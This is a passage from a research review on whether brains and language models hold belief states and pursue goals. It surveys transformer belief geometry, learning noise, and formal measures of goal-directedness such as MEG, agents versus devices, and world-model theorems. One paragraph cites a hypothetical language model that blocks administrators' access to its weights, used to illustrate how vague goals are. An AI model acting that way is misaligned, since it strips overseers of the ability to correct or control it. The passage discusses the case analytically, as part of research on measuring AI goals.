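Networks with only two units could also predict reward accurately, although they poorly encoded the full set of beliefs, which covered 25 hidden conditions. So a dopamine signal that looks Bayesian does not prove that the brain holds a full belief state, because a much smaller summary, good enough for predicting reward, would produce the same signal. For premise 1, these results weaken the evidence for beliefs in brains, but they also offer support by showing that training on reward alone can produce belief-like states in a large enough network.

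### Belief states in transformers

In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at each token draw on all the earlier ones. Shai and colleagues first demonstrated belief geometry in transformers in 2024, using networks trained only to predict the next symbol in sequences from small hidden Markov models. For a model with three hidden conditions, the beliefs that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, when drawn in a triangle. The researchers found the same fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional activity.

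A harder case used sequences in which two random binary digits come before a third, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-digit forecasts. The match appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

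Shai and colleagues did not establish how the network arrived at these states. Bayes' rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer handles all the positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention gets round this by adding up a separate correction from each symbol:

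belief ≈ prior + Σ (belief given that symbol alone − prior)

In one network, each step further back multiplied a symbol's weight by 0.55, because older symbols are weaker evidence about a condition that keeps changing. Attention simply adds these weighted contributions, ignoring how pieces of evidence interact, so it produces a fractal of the wrong shape. The next part of the network changes it to nearly the right shape. This is evidence that the network gets close to the textbook answer through a mechanism that differs from the textbook procedure.

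*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that small transformers matched exact Bayesian probabilities to within a thousandth of a bit or better, on tasks too large for them to memorise. Simpler networks of the same capacity did far worse. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports largely the same geometry in recurrent networks as in transformers, as one would expect if the geometry comes from the structure of the data.

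These results are hard to extend to language because a joint belief about many hidden variables needs a probability for every combination of their values, far more than a network can hold. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks keep a separate belief about each variable instead. They used five independent hidden processes and merged their outputs into single symbols. A joint belief would take 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would take only 10, and the networks used about 10. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, so that separate beliefs lost information, the networks still learned separate beliefs early in training and added dimensions only later. This tendency to represent the world in parts could let a network of limited size keep useful, if imperfect, beliefs about a complicated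 world.

### From artificial sequences to ordinary text

Nobody knows the hidden variables behind ordinary English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while the experimenter nudged its activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and a 5% chance of changing to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

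A linear formula recovered the correct beliefs about the current direction from the new network's activity with an R² of 0.49. Its best guess was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew fully how the text was made. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, without the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the eight kinds of nudge, and only the remaining 0.08 reflects knowledge of how the hidden condition changes. That advantage disappeared on the opening stretch of each document, before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring does not help.

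Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B, an existing model with no planted structure, and found 13 groups of features that looked as if they might form a triangle or a similar shape. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. One of these five seemed to concern first, second and third person, and pushing the activity towards a corner of its shape also tended to change the text in the expected way. But its predictive advantage held only near the corners, not in between, where a true mixture of possibilities should matter most. These groups are promising candidates, but they are weak evidence that a language model's beliefs generally take this form.

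Tests with artificial sequences in the prompt show more clearly what large pretrained models do. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sequences from 75 different hidden Markov models, with no further training. As the sequences grew longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer. No single algorithm explained how they did this. Some behaviour fitted a method that updates a belief, and some fitted methods that only look up what tended to follow the last few symbols. They also found information that an analyst could read in early layers but that the model did not use, because later layers bypassed it.

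The network results are strong evidence that training for prediction can produce belief states, including states that cover more than the next token. Whether a large language model has such states for a particular subject has to be determined case by case.

### Where the randomness comes from

According to Premise 1, both systems also sample their actions. A language model literally does this, and engineers can adjust the sampling by dividing every score by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax.

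In the earlier example, a model gave "Georgia" 62.9% and "Atlanta" 33.8%. At a temperature of 0.5, these would become about 77% and 22%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one and the randomness disappears. The network's latent state for that token is the same at every temperature, because the token is drawn after the network has finished computing.

People have no such dial, and their choices vary for other reasons. Findling and colleagues (2019), in *Computational noise in reward-guided learning drives behavioral variability in volatile environments*, studied people choosing between options whose payoffs kept changing. People often picked the option that, going by past payoffs, seemed worse. The usual explanation is that they were exploring, or that the final choice had a random element. Findling and colleagues considered the possibility that the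 *learning* was imprecise:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value) + noise

where α is the learning rate. Suppose option A has a value of 60, option B has a value of 55, and A now pays 50. With a learning rate of 0.2, A's value should fall to 58, and the person should choose A again. If noise takes off another 4 points, A falls to 54 and the person chooses B. This looks random to an observer who has calculated the values exactly, but the person has simply chosen the option with the higher remembered value.

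The two explanations predict different later choices. A random draw at the moment of choice does not change the remembered values, whereas noise in learning stays in memory and affects later choices. Using this difference, Findling and colleagues attributed most, but not all, of the seemingly irrational choices to noise in learning. The size of the noise also correlated with pupil dilation and with activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Their conclusion depends on models fitted to one kind of task.

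Randomness therefore enters at different steps of the two-line description from the previous section. A language model computes its state exactly and then draws an action at random, whereas Findling's participants updated their state imprecisely and then mostly took the action it favoured. The contrast is less sharp over a long text, because each token the model draws becomes part of its input and can change everything after it. An engineer can still turn off the random sampling with one setting.

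Some neuroscientists propose a third role for randomness, in which variable brain activity represents uncertainty. When an image could show a small car nearby or a large one further off, activity would switch between patterns for the two, spending more time on the likelier one. This hypothesis predicts that activity varies less when the image is clear. It competes with theories, including most versions of predictive coding, in which the brain represents uncertainty without such switching. Evidence for the hypothesis would not show that people draw their actions at random, because a brain that samples what might be true could still choose its action by a fixed rule. Findling's noise is different from this sampling, since it is an error in a calculation and represents nothing.

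"Policy" is a fair word for both people and language models, because it requires only that actions have probabilities. Sampling is an actual step in how a language model produces its output, but as far as anyone has shown, it is only a statistical description of how people act.

### Actions, memory, continual learning and the body

Critics of the comparison accept that brains and networks both predict, but stress that brains predict the results of their own movements. Rao and colleagues cite recordings in mice in which researchers could detect a coming movement from activity in most of the cortex they imaged, including areas usually labelled sensory. The parts of the brain that command a movement also send copies of the command to other areas, which can then anticipate how the movement will feel. Rao and colleagues argue that a language model can write that an avocado is soft without ever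 having pressed one and felt it give.

One reply is that a language model's tokens are actions, and that the model receives each one back as input. When the model runs as an agent, a token can also start a search or a program whose result comes back as text. Researchers have decoded maps and plans from the internal activity of one such agent. Rao and colleagues call a language model's actions "pseudo-actions" and object that one network has to handle both the world and the model's own behaviour, which they would prefer to give to separate parts. Their objection is about good design, but the definition of a latent state requires only that the state take past actions into account, and a language model's state does.

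Brains and transformers remember recent input differently. The cortex can't keep a complete record of it, so it relies on the hippocampus to store selected episodes, which the brain can replay during rest. A transformer can access every token in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. It therefore remembers that text far more exactly than a person would, but it doesn't select what to keep. Rao and colleagues note that models often overlook information in the middle of a long text and lose whatever falls outside the window. Engineers can partly address these problems by adding a store that the model searches, but the search often returns misleading passages on the right topic.

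Continual learning is a harder difference to dismiss, because animals keep learning from experience while a language model's weights normally stay fixed during use. Mathis describes mice that explored a labyrinth and then learned the way to a water spout in about ten tries, roughly a thousand times faster than mice learn standard two-choice laboratory tasks. In Sun and colleagues' corridor task, three trained mice needed an average of 147 trials to learn a new pair of wall patterns, compared with 483 for the original pair, and reused most of their existing hippocampal states.

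Defenders can point out that a model with fixed weights still adapts to its prompt. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 a thousand numbers with an average of 300, then switched the average to 700 without warning. The model's predictions soon centred on 700. They also became more spread out, as if uncertainty had increased, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. This learning is fast but lasts only as long as the numbers stay in the context window, whereas the mice kept what they had learned from one day to the next.

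A different kind of objection concerns the body. Spaak observes that the nervous system's ultimate task is to control a body, and that inferring hidden states is at best a means to that end. Engineers can give a model movements to predict by connecting it to cameras and a robot arm, but this doesn't give it anything like hunger or injury, which make some outcomes matter to an animal before it has learned anything. Premise 1 can survive this objection because it doesn't address why a system acts. The objection is stronger against premise 2, because hunger and pain are part of what evolution supplied, and a defender has to say what in a network's training corresponds to them.

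## When a system's outputs can be read as pursuing an objective

Hunger gives an animal something to pursue, but people also predict the behavior of systems that have nothing like hunger, such as chess programs, by attributing goals to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

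Dennett compared this with two other strategies. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and its physical make-up, which works well for a rock sliding down a slope. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. The best choice depends partly on the observer. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, and who would no more need to attribute beliefs and desires to people than people do to thermostats. He still thought that beliefs and desires pick out real patterns in behaviour, and that these patterns are unusually predictive for their simplicity.

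### Describing a system as having a goal, and its having one

Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", and on this definition there is no further fact to discover. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes the definition but thinks it makes agency depend too much on the observer. List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than what agency consists of, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

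The two views can differ about a puppet. An audience can predict a puppet's movements very well by supposing that it wants to catch a crocodile. Taken literally, Dennett's definition would make the puppet an intentional system. On List's view, the audience has some evidence of agency, but the sight of the puppeteer's hand outweighs it. A follower of Dennett could reply that the audience's only mistake is where it draws the system's boundary, and that the puppet and puppeteer together have the goal.

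Both views need an account of when the intentional stance is useful. Finding a goal that fits the behaviour can't be enough, because some goal fits any behaviour.

### Every policy maximises some utility function

Take any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation. Define a utility function over complete histories of what the system observed and did:

U(history) = 1 if every action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise

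No policy can average more than 1, and this policy always scores 1, so it maximises U. A stone, for example, maximises the function that gives 1 for lying still. If the policy randomises, let U be 1 whenever every action is one the policy might have taken. The policy again always scores 1, though other policies may do equally well.

This result is as uninformative as the bare latent-state description. An observer must know what the system does before writing down U, so U adds no new predictions.

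The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. The ambiguity gets worse if the observer doesn't know what the system believes. A mouse that always walks away from cheese might dislike cheese, or might like it and be wrong about where it is. Watching the mouse in several environments helps narrow down the possibilities.

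A useful definition therefore has to restrict the goals that an observer may propose. It can penalise complicated goals, limit goals to certain outcomes, or require the system's internal states to fit the interpretation.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make goals compete with a rival kind of explanation. A "device" description states directly which outputs follow which inputs. An "agent" description states a utility function and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it. Let M_g be the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and M_d the same for the device descriptions. If an observer starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

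P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The weights can favour short descriptions, for instance by halving with each extra bit of length. The trivial utility function then has no advantage over a device description, because it has to list everything the policy does and so is no shorter.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if it is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". For a game-playing computer, they use AlphaGo's policy network. A device description would consist mostly of an enormous list of weights, but the network's goal is just to win. The network can play Go well by reacting only to the current board, without searching ahead, so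 an agent description can suit a system that doesn't plan.

One test of the method uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent in this world has one of the balloons as its goal. A device moves based only on what is in the cell ahead and which way it last moved. This gives 24 possible situations, and about 280 trillion possible sets of fixed reactions to them.

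With their formulas, a short walk can be enough to tell an agent clearly from a device. Suppose the triangle makes 12 moves, and each time it picks the only one of four possible moves that brings it closer to the red balloon. Suppose also that it meets four situations three times each and always reacts to each in the same way. Under the red-balloon hypothesis, averaged over all possible error rates, the 12 moves have a probability of 1/13. This hypothesis has a quarter of the weight among agents, so M_g is at least 1/52. Under the device hypothesis, the four reactions have to be estimated separately. Each set of three identical reactions has a probability of 1/20, so M_d is (1/20)^4, or 1/160,000. The odds are therefore at least 3,000 to 1 in favour of an agent.

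If the triangle reacts just as regularly but makes the best move for each balloon only half the time, M_g falls to about one in 9 million, and the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of a device.

Whether a system looks like an agent also depends on how the observer measures the complexity of a description. If only length matters, a device description can contain a general-purpose planner followed by a goal, so the agent description can never be shorter by more than the length of the planner. If computing time matters too, device descriptions are penalized for the time their planners take to run, while agent descriptions are not penalized for planning. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, and suggest counting the length of the goal twice to compensate. This difference between the two measures is a mathematical version of the point about Martians, since an observer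 with unlimited computing power gains little from the intentional stance.

### How much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how goal-directed a system is, rather than classifying it as goal-directed or not. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a goal than by guessing at random.

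In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row. It sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The proposed utility function U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. To turn this into predictions, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the mouse could have, and for each level take the policy that is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, these policies have the form

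π(d | s) = exp(β U(s, d)) / Σ exp(β U(s, d′))

where s is the side the cheese is on, d is the mouse's move, and the sum covers all possible moves d′. The number β says how strongly the mouse pursues the goal. At zero the mouse moves at random, and at high values it almost always goes to the cheese.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is log 2, because e^β is then 2, e^(−β) is 1/2, and 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is

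0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess would give log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Over 20 runs, this would typically give odds of about 47 to 1 for the cheese hypothesis over random movement. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum with two options.

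The same method gives scores for other mice, and for a different candidate goal, that of moving in a particular direction:

| Mouse | Score for cheese | Score for direction of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

The mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as the perfect cheese-seeker because a large negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MEG measures how unlikely a system's results on some goal are to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is as hard to do by accident as always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could instead be negative for a system that does worse than chance. That version is better for learning what a system is trying to bring about.

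The mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable, but its direction doesn't depend on where the cheese is. If the utility function could depend on both the side the cheese is on and the direction of movement, every mouse with fixed responses would score 0.69, and the result would again be trivial. The measure is informative only if the candidate goals concern outcomes, not the actions themselves. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would give little insight. An observer would have to choose something that the text brings about, such as a booked flight or a deleted file.

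They also tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. Policies scored lower the more often they chose a move at random. Optimal policies scored lower when the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, because doing well on an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. But the score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its route better than the goal its policy was optimal for.

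MEG can't always separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. For example, if a trader's trades affect what they can buy only through their bank balance, the trader will score at least as high for the balance as for anything the money buys.

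*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) measures goal-directedness without naming a specific goal. It estimates how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward function than from picking a policy at random. In small artificial worlds, the policies that looked optimised were less likely to stay in the same state and tended to keep more states within reach. A stricter version uses only reward functions that are zero almost everywhere, where a policy can usually earn reward only by looking several steps ahead. The method still depends on an assumption about which kinds of reward function count as goals.

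### Beliefs that must be consistent but need not be true

All these tests use behaviour alone. Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer also knows how the system works inside. The observer assigns a belief to each internal state and proposes a goal for the system. Biehl and Virgo set two conditions for interpreting the system as an agent. When an input changes the system's state, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The system's output must also be the best action for its current belief and the proposed goal.

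In the tiger problem, the counter tracks which door is ahead. If a lead of one on the left stands for a belief of 0.85, another cue from the left must move the counter to a state that stands for 0.97. A machine that ignored the second cue would stay in the same state, which can't stand for both beliefs, so the observer would have to reject this interpretation.

Biehl and Virgo's own example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1, built from the known solution to a textbook problem. It takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. Suppose the number is 0.5 and the machine receives a signal labelled 1. Its update rule moves it to 0.648. On the proposed interpretation, the number is the probability of one of two hidden conditions. After the machine's action, that condition has a probability of 0.45, and signal 1 has a probability of 0.9 under that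 condition and 0.4 under the other. Bayes' rule gives

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The two conditions refer only to the machine and the proposed interpretation, not to the machine's surroundings. If the tiger counter were put in a room where the cues are pure noise, it would still update exactly like a player who thinks the cues are 85% reliable. It would also open doors as confidently as that player, often choosing the wrong one. The interpretation would assign it false beliefs, but they would be consistent with one another and with its actions. This is an advantage for a theory of agency, because people with false beliefs also pursue goals.

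The conditions can rule out a particular interpretation, but a system isn't necessarily interesting just because some interpretation meets them. If an observer proposes a world with only one hidden state and a reward of zero for everything, the belief never has to change and every action is equally good, so any machine meets the conditions if ties are allowed. The definition also requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal action, which excludes systems that are only roughly rational. Neither people nor large networks would qualify under any detailed interpretation.

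### Missing cheese, vague goals and rival mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from a series of awkward cases that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If the mouse's maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese can't be told apart from one that wanders at random. A similar problem arises if a stone replaces the mouse, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

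MEG gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that if every possible behaviour scores zero, the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. MacDermott and colleagues can agree, because they present MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter who suspects that the mouse is looking for cheese can put some back and watch. Rajcic and Søgaard see promise in first measuring what a system can do and then how fully it uses those capabilities.

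A more serious problem is how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can swap the cheese or feed the mouse beforehand, but some distinction will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate a worrying AI goal with a language model that blocks administrators' access to its weights. Such a model might be trying to keep people out permanently or only to finish a task without interruption, and the difference would matter a great deal once the task was done.

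This objection shows that behaviour doesn't reveal one complete and exact goal. An observer can still compare two candidate goals that make different predictions, as the search for the best utility function did on the grid with the cliff. Human goals are vague in the same way. Someone who goes out to buy cheese may never have considered whether cream cheese would do, but a friend can still predict that they will go to the shop.

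In Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, two mice move at the same time and compete for the cheese. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The observer can avoid this by treating the second mouse as part of the first one's environment, but only if the second mouse has settled habits and doesn't keep adapting to the first. This problem limits how well we can measure AI agents that work among people and other agents.

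### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) divide agency into four properties: having a boundary with the surroundings, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to pursue it. They argue, more generally, that an observer can't decide whether a system has any of these without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

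Where a neural network's boundary lies depends on the observer's choice. An observer could include the random-number generator that draws the actions, count only the network, or count only its last few layers. Quantities such as the best policy can change with the boundary. Whether a system adapts also depends on a choice of definition. A fixed policy is adaptive if that means responding to what it observes, but not if it means changing its response to the same observation. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of keeping the room at that temperature.

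Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and admit they haven't given a formal proof. The argument establishes that a claim about agency is incomplete until the speaker specifies a frame, but not that all frames are equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who agree on a frame can measure a car's speed and find that one of them was wrong. Once an observer has chosen the cheese as the outcome and left or right as the actions, it is a fact that the 80% mouse scores 0.19. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly answers the worry that goals are mere interpretation by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit.

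Abel and colleagues also suggest choosing the frame that predicts or explains the most, which is Dennett's criterion again. This criterion works well for comparing descriptions of what a system has already done, but people usually attribute a goal to predict what the system will do next, perhaps in a situation no one has observed.

### What behaviour leaves open about new situations

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer can know a system's goal and still be unable to predict what the system will do. Its example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI has an accurate model of how both affect its present patients, and it always picks the one it expects to give better results. The observer can see the patients' blood pressure and whether they recover. The patients belong to five equally common types, two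 of which naturally have good blood pressure, but neither the AI nor the observer can see which type a patient is.

Now the hospital starts to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Two different world models fit everything the observer has seen:

| Share of patients who recover | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen so far, naturally good blood pressure | 1 in 2 | 2 in 2 |
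| Seen so far, other patients | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| With the second drug, according to the first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the second drug, according to the second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment B, and one with the second would choose treatment A. Their past behaviour would be identical. The models make different predictions about how the other three types of patient would respond if a drug improved their blood pressure, which nobody has seen happen.

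Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, the observer compares one treatment's worst case with the other's best case. At worst, treatment B cures only the two types already known to benefit, or 40% of patients. At best, treatment A cures half the patients of those two types and all of the other three, or 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If 90% of patients had naturally good blood pressure and recovered at the same rates, B would cure at least 90% and A at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

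An observer can therefore trust a goal-based prediction more when the new situation resembles common cases from the old ones. The result also matters to the debate between Dennett and List, because predictive success over a limited range of situations shows that the intentional stance is useful there but is weaker evidence of what a system would pursue elsewhere. To learn more, an observer has to test the system under changed conditions or look inside it. The result also assumes, in the observer's favor, that the AI acts optimally and that the observer can see how well the AI does by its own standard.

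### Why general competence requires a world model

A system that can achieve many different goals needs a model of how its environment works, whereas a chess program needs very little information about the world and a thermostat needs almost none. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. Its theorem shows how to work out the environment from a policy and its goals. Planning, by comparison, works out a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from an environment and a policy.

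They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see its current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent must have at least two possible actions. It receives a goal as part of its input and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A repair robot, for instance, might have the goal of either fixing a machine through a fixed series of operations or finding an engineer. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. Finally, the agent must be competent enough that, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

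In the proof, a researcher extracts the agent's knowledge by offering it either-or goals. Suppose the researcher wants to know how often pressing a certain button opens a door, and the true answer is 35%. The agent must press the button 20 times, and its first action chooses between two targets. If that action is a, the door must open at most k times. If it is b, the door must open more than k times. For k = 6, the second target is likelier, with a 58% chance of success. For k = 7, the first is likelier, with a 60% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches its first action from b to a as k rises from 6 to 7, so the researcher can infer a probability of about 7/20, or 35%.

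Repeating this for every action and state recovers the rules of the whole environment. If the true probability is P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 35% and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for goals of depth 101 and about 2 for goals of depth 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. Its choices show at most which action is more likely to work, not its probability of success.

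One experiment tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

This result is informative, unlike the trivial utility function, because it assumes the agent succeeds at goals that someone else specified. Older theorems in decision theory show that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, an observer can describe it as having beliefs and a utility function. Richens and colleagues point out that those beliefs may be unrelated to the real environment, and that an observer may be able to assign beliefs even to a purely random policy. In their theorem, the agent's choices must contain accurate information about what its actions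 do.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that any part of it looks like a model. A researcher could recover the environment from the policy even if the policy were a vast table of responses. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a lasting objective of its own. The goal is an input that changes from one request to the next, so a system could be extremely good at pursuing goals but have none until someone supplies one.

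*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The extended theorem covers agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two targets would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, so a researcher could learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the researcher looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to choose one target than the other. The error still shrinks as the goals get deeper, but the guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't randomise.

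The theorem also applies to agents that can't fully see their surroundings, and even to agents that see nothing useful. Cifuentes admits this is counterintuitive. It holds because the goals concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After its first choice, the agent can move at random until it has pressed the button often enough, since the theorem sets no time limit. It only has to know which target is more likely. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing how the hidden world works. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

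The assumption of competence across so many goals is also very strong. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for a suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state, no bound on the failure rate below 100% can hold for goals of every depth. This does limited damage to the proof by Richens and colleagues, which needs only a small family of goals. But Lu and colleagues argue that real agents know some parts of their environment well and others badly. An agent that shops online may depend on a few crucial steps, such as logging in or submitting a form, and be quite wrong about pages it never needs.

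They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, its choices yield an accurate estimate of the transition's probability, whatever it does elsewhere. Checking the estimate requires the true probability, so the procedure can show what an agent knows about a well-understood environment but is less useful where the agent knows more than its examiners.

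## Tests of whether language models pursue objectives

### Which entity is the agent

When researchers measure goal-directedness in a language model, it is unclear which system they should treat as the agent. It could be the network's weights, a fixed file that the developer runs in thousands of conversations at once. It could be a single conversation, meaning the weights together with the text so far and the latent state they produce. Or it could be the character that the text portrays, such as a chatbot's helpful assistant or a villain in a story.

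These candidates can have different goals. Suppose two lawyers use the same model, one to argue for a tenant and the other to argue for the landlord. Each conversation is easy to predict from a goal about who should win, but a single goal that predicts both has to be more general, such as helping whoever is asking. If one of the lawyers then asks for a story about a poisoner, the poisoner's goal is to kill someone, while the conversation is directed at finishing the story.

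Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) introduced the view that language models infer, though imperfectly, what a text's writer believes and wants, and continue the text accordingly. Inferring these helps a model predict text because what people write depends on them. The training text comes from millions of people who disagree, so the weights are unlikely to encode a single set of beliefs and goals. But once a prompt indicates who is writing, the model can continue as that person would.

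This account fits a base model best. Later training makes one character, the assistant, appear in almost every conversation. If that character has stable aims, they are also a fairly stable feature of the weights, and it matters less which candidate the observer picks.

### Philosophical arguments about desires and intentions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein hold that a system must have internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act in order to have beliefs and desires. They think research on the inner workings of language models has shown that the models have such representations. They leave open whether the models have such dispositions, because the evidence on how models act is inconclusive.

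In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Goldstein and Harvey Lederman attribute desires much as Dennett does, by asking which ones make the best sense of a system's behaviour. By that standard, a desire to continue text as its authors would have explains a finished chatbot's behaviour poorly. Someone who assumes that the chatbot wants to help will correctly predict that it answers a question, whereas GPT-2 might have continued the question as part of an invented history book.

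Keith Frankish proposes a much narrower aim in *What Are Large Language Models Doing?* (2024). He compares a language model to a chess program, but one that plays a game of chatting in which the moves are replies. A good move doesn't require a wish to inform the user. The reply "your flight is booked" could be a good move because it suits the conversation, whether or not there is a booking.

A language model generates one token at a time, but it could carry a plan forward in the text or in the values the network stores for earlier tokens. Researchers therefore have to look for such plans to test a more thorough sceptic's view that a model cannot have intentions at all, since an intention commits an agent to a course of action. Frankish's proposal that a model aims only at suitable replies can also be tested. Such a system should behave differently from one that aims at outcomes when a reply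 can look right without being true.

### Navigating a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They looked for a goal in its behaviour and for beliefs and plans in its internal activity. The goal came from the prompt, so the candidate agent was a single conversation.

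The model received a square grid as text, with one token per cell, and moved one step at a time towards a goal cell. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open floors to mazes. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each. They stopped a run when it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest route.

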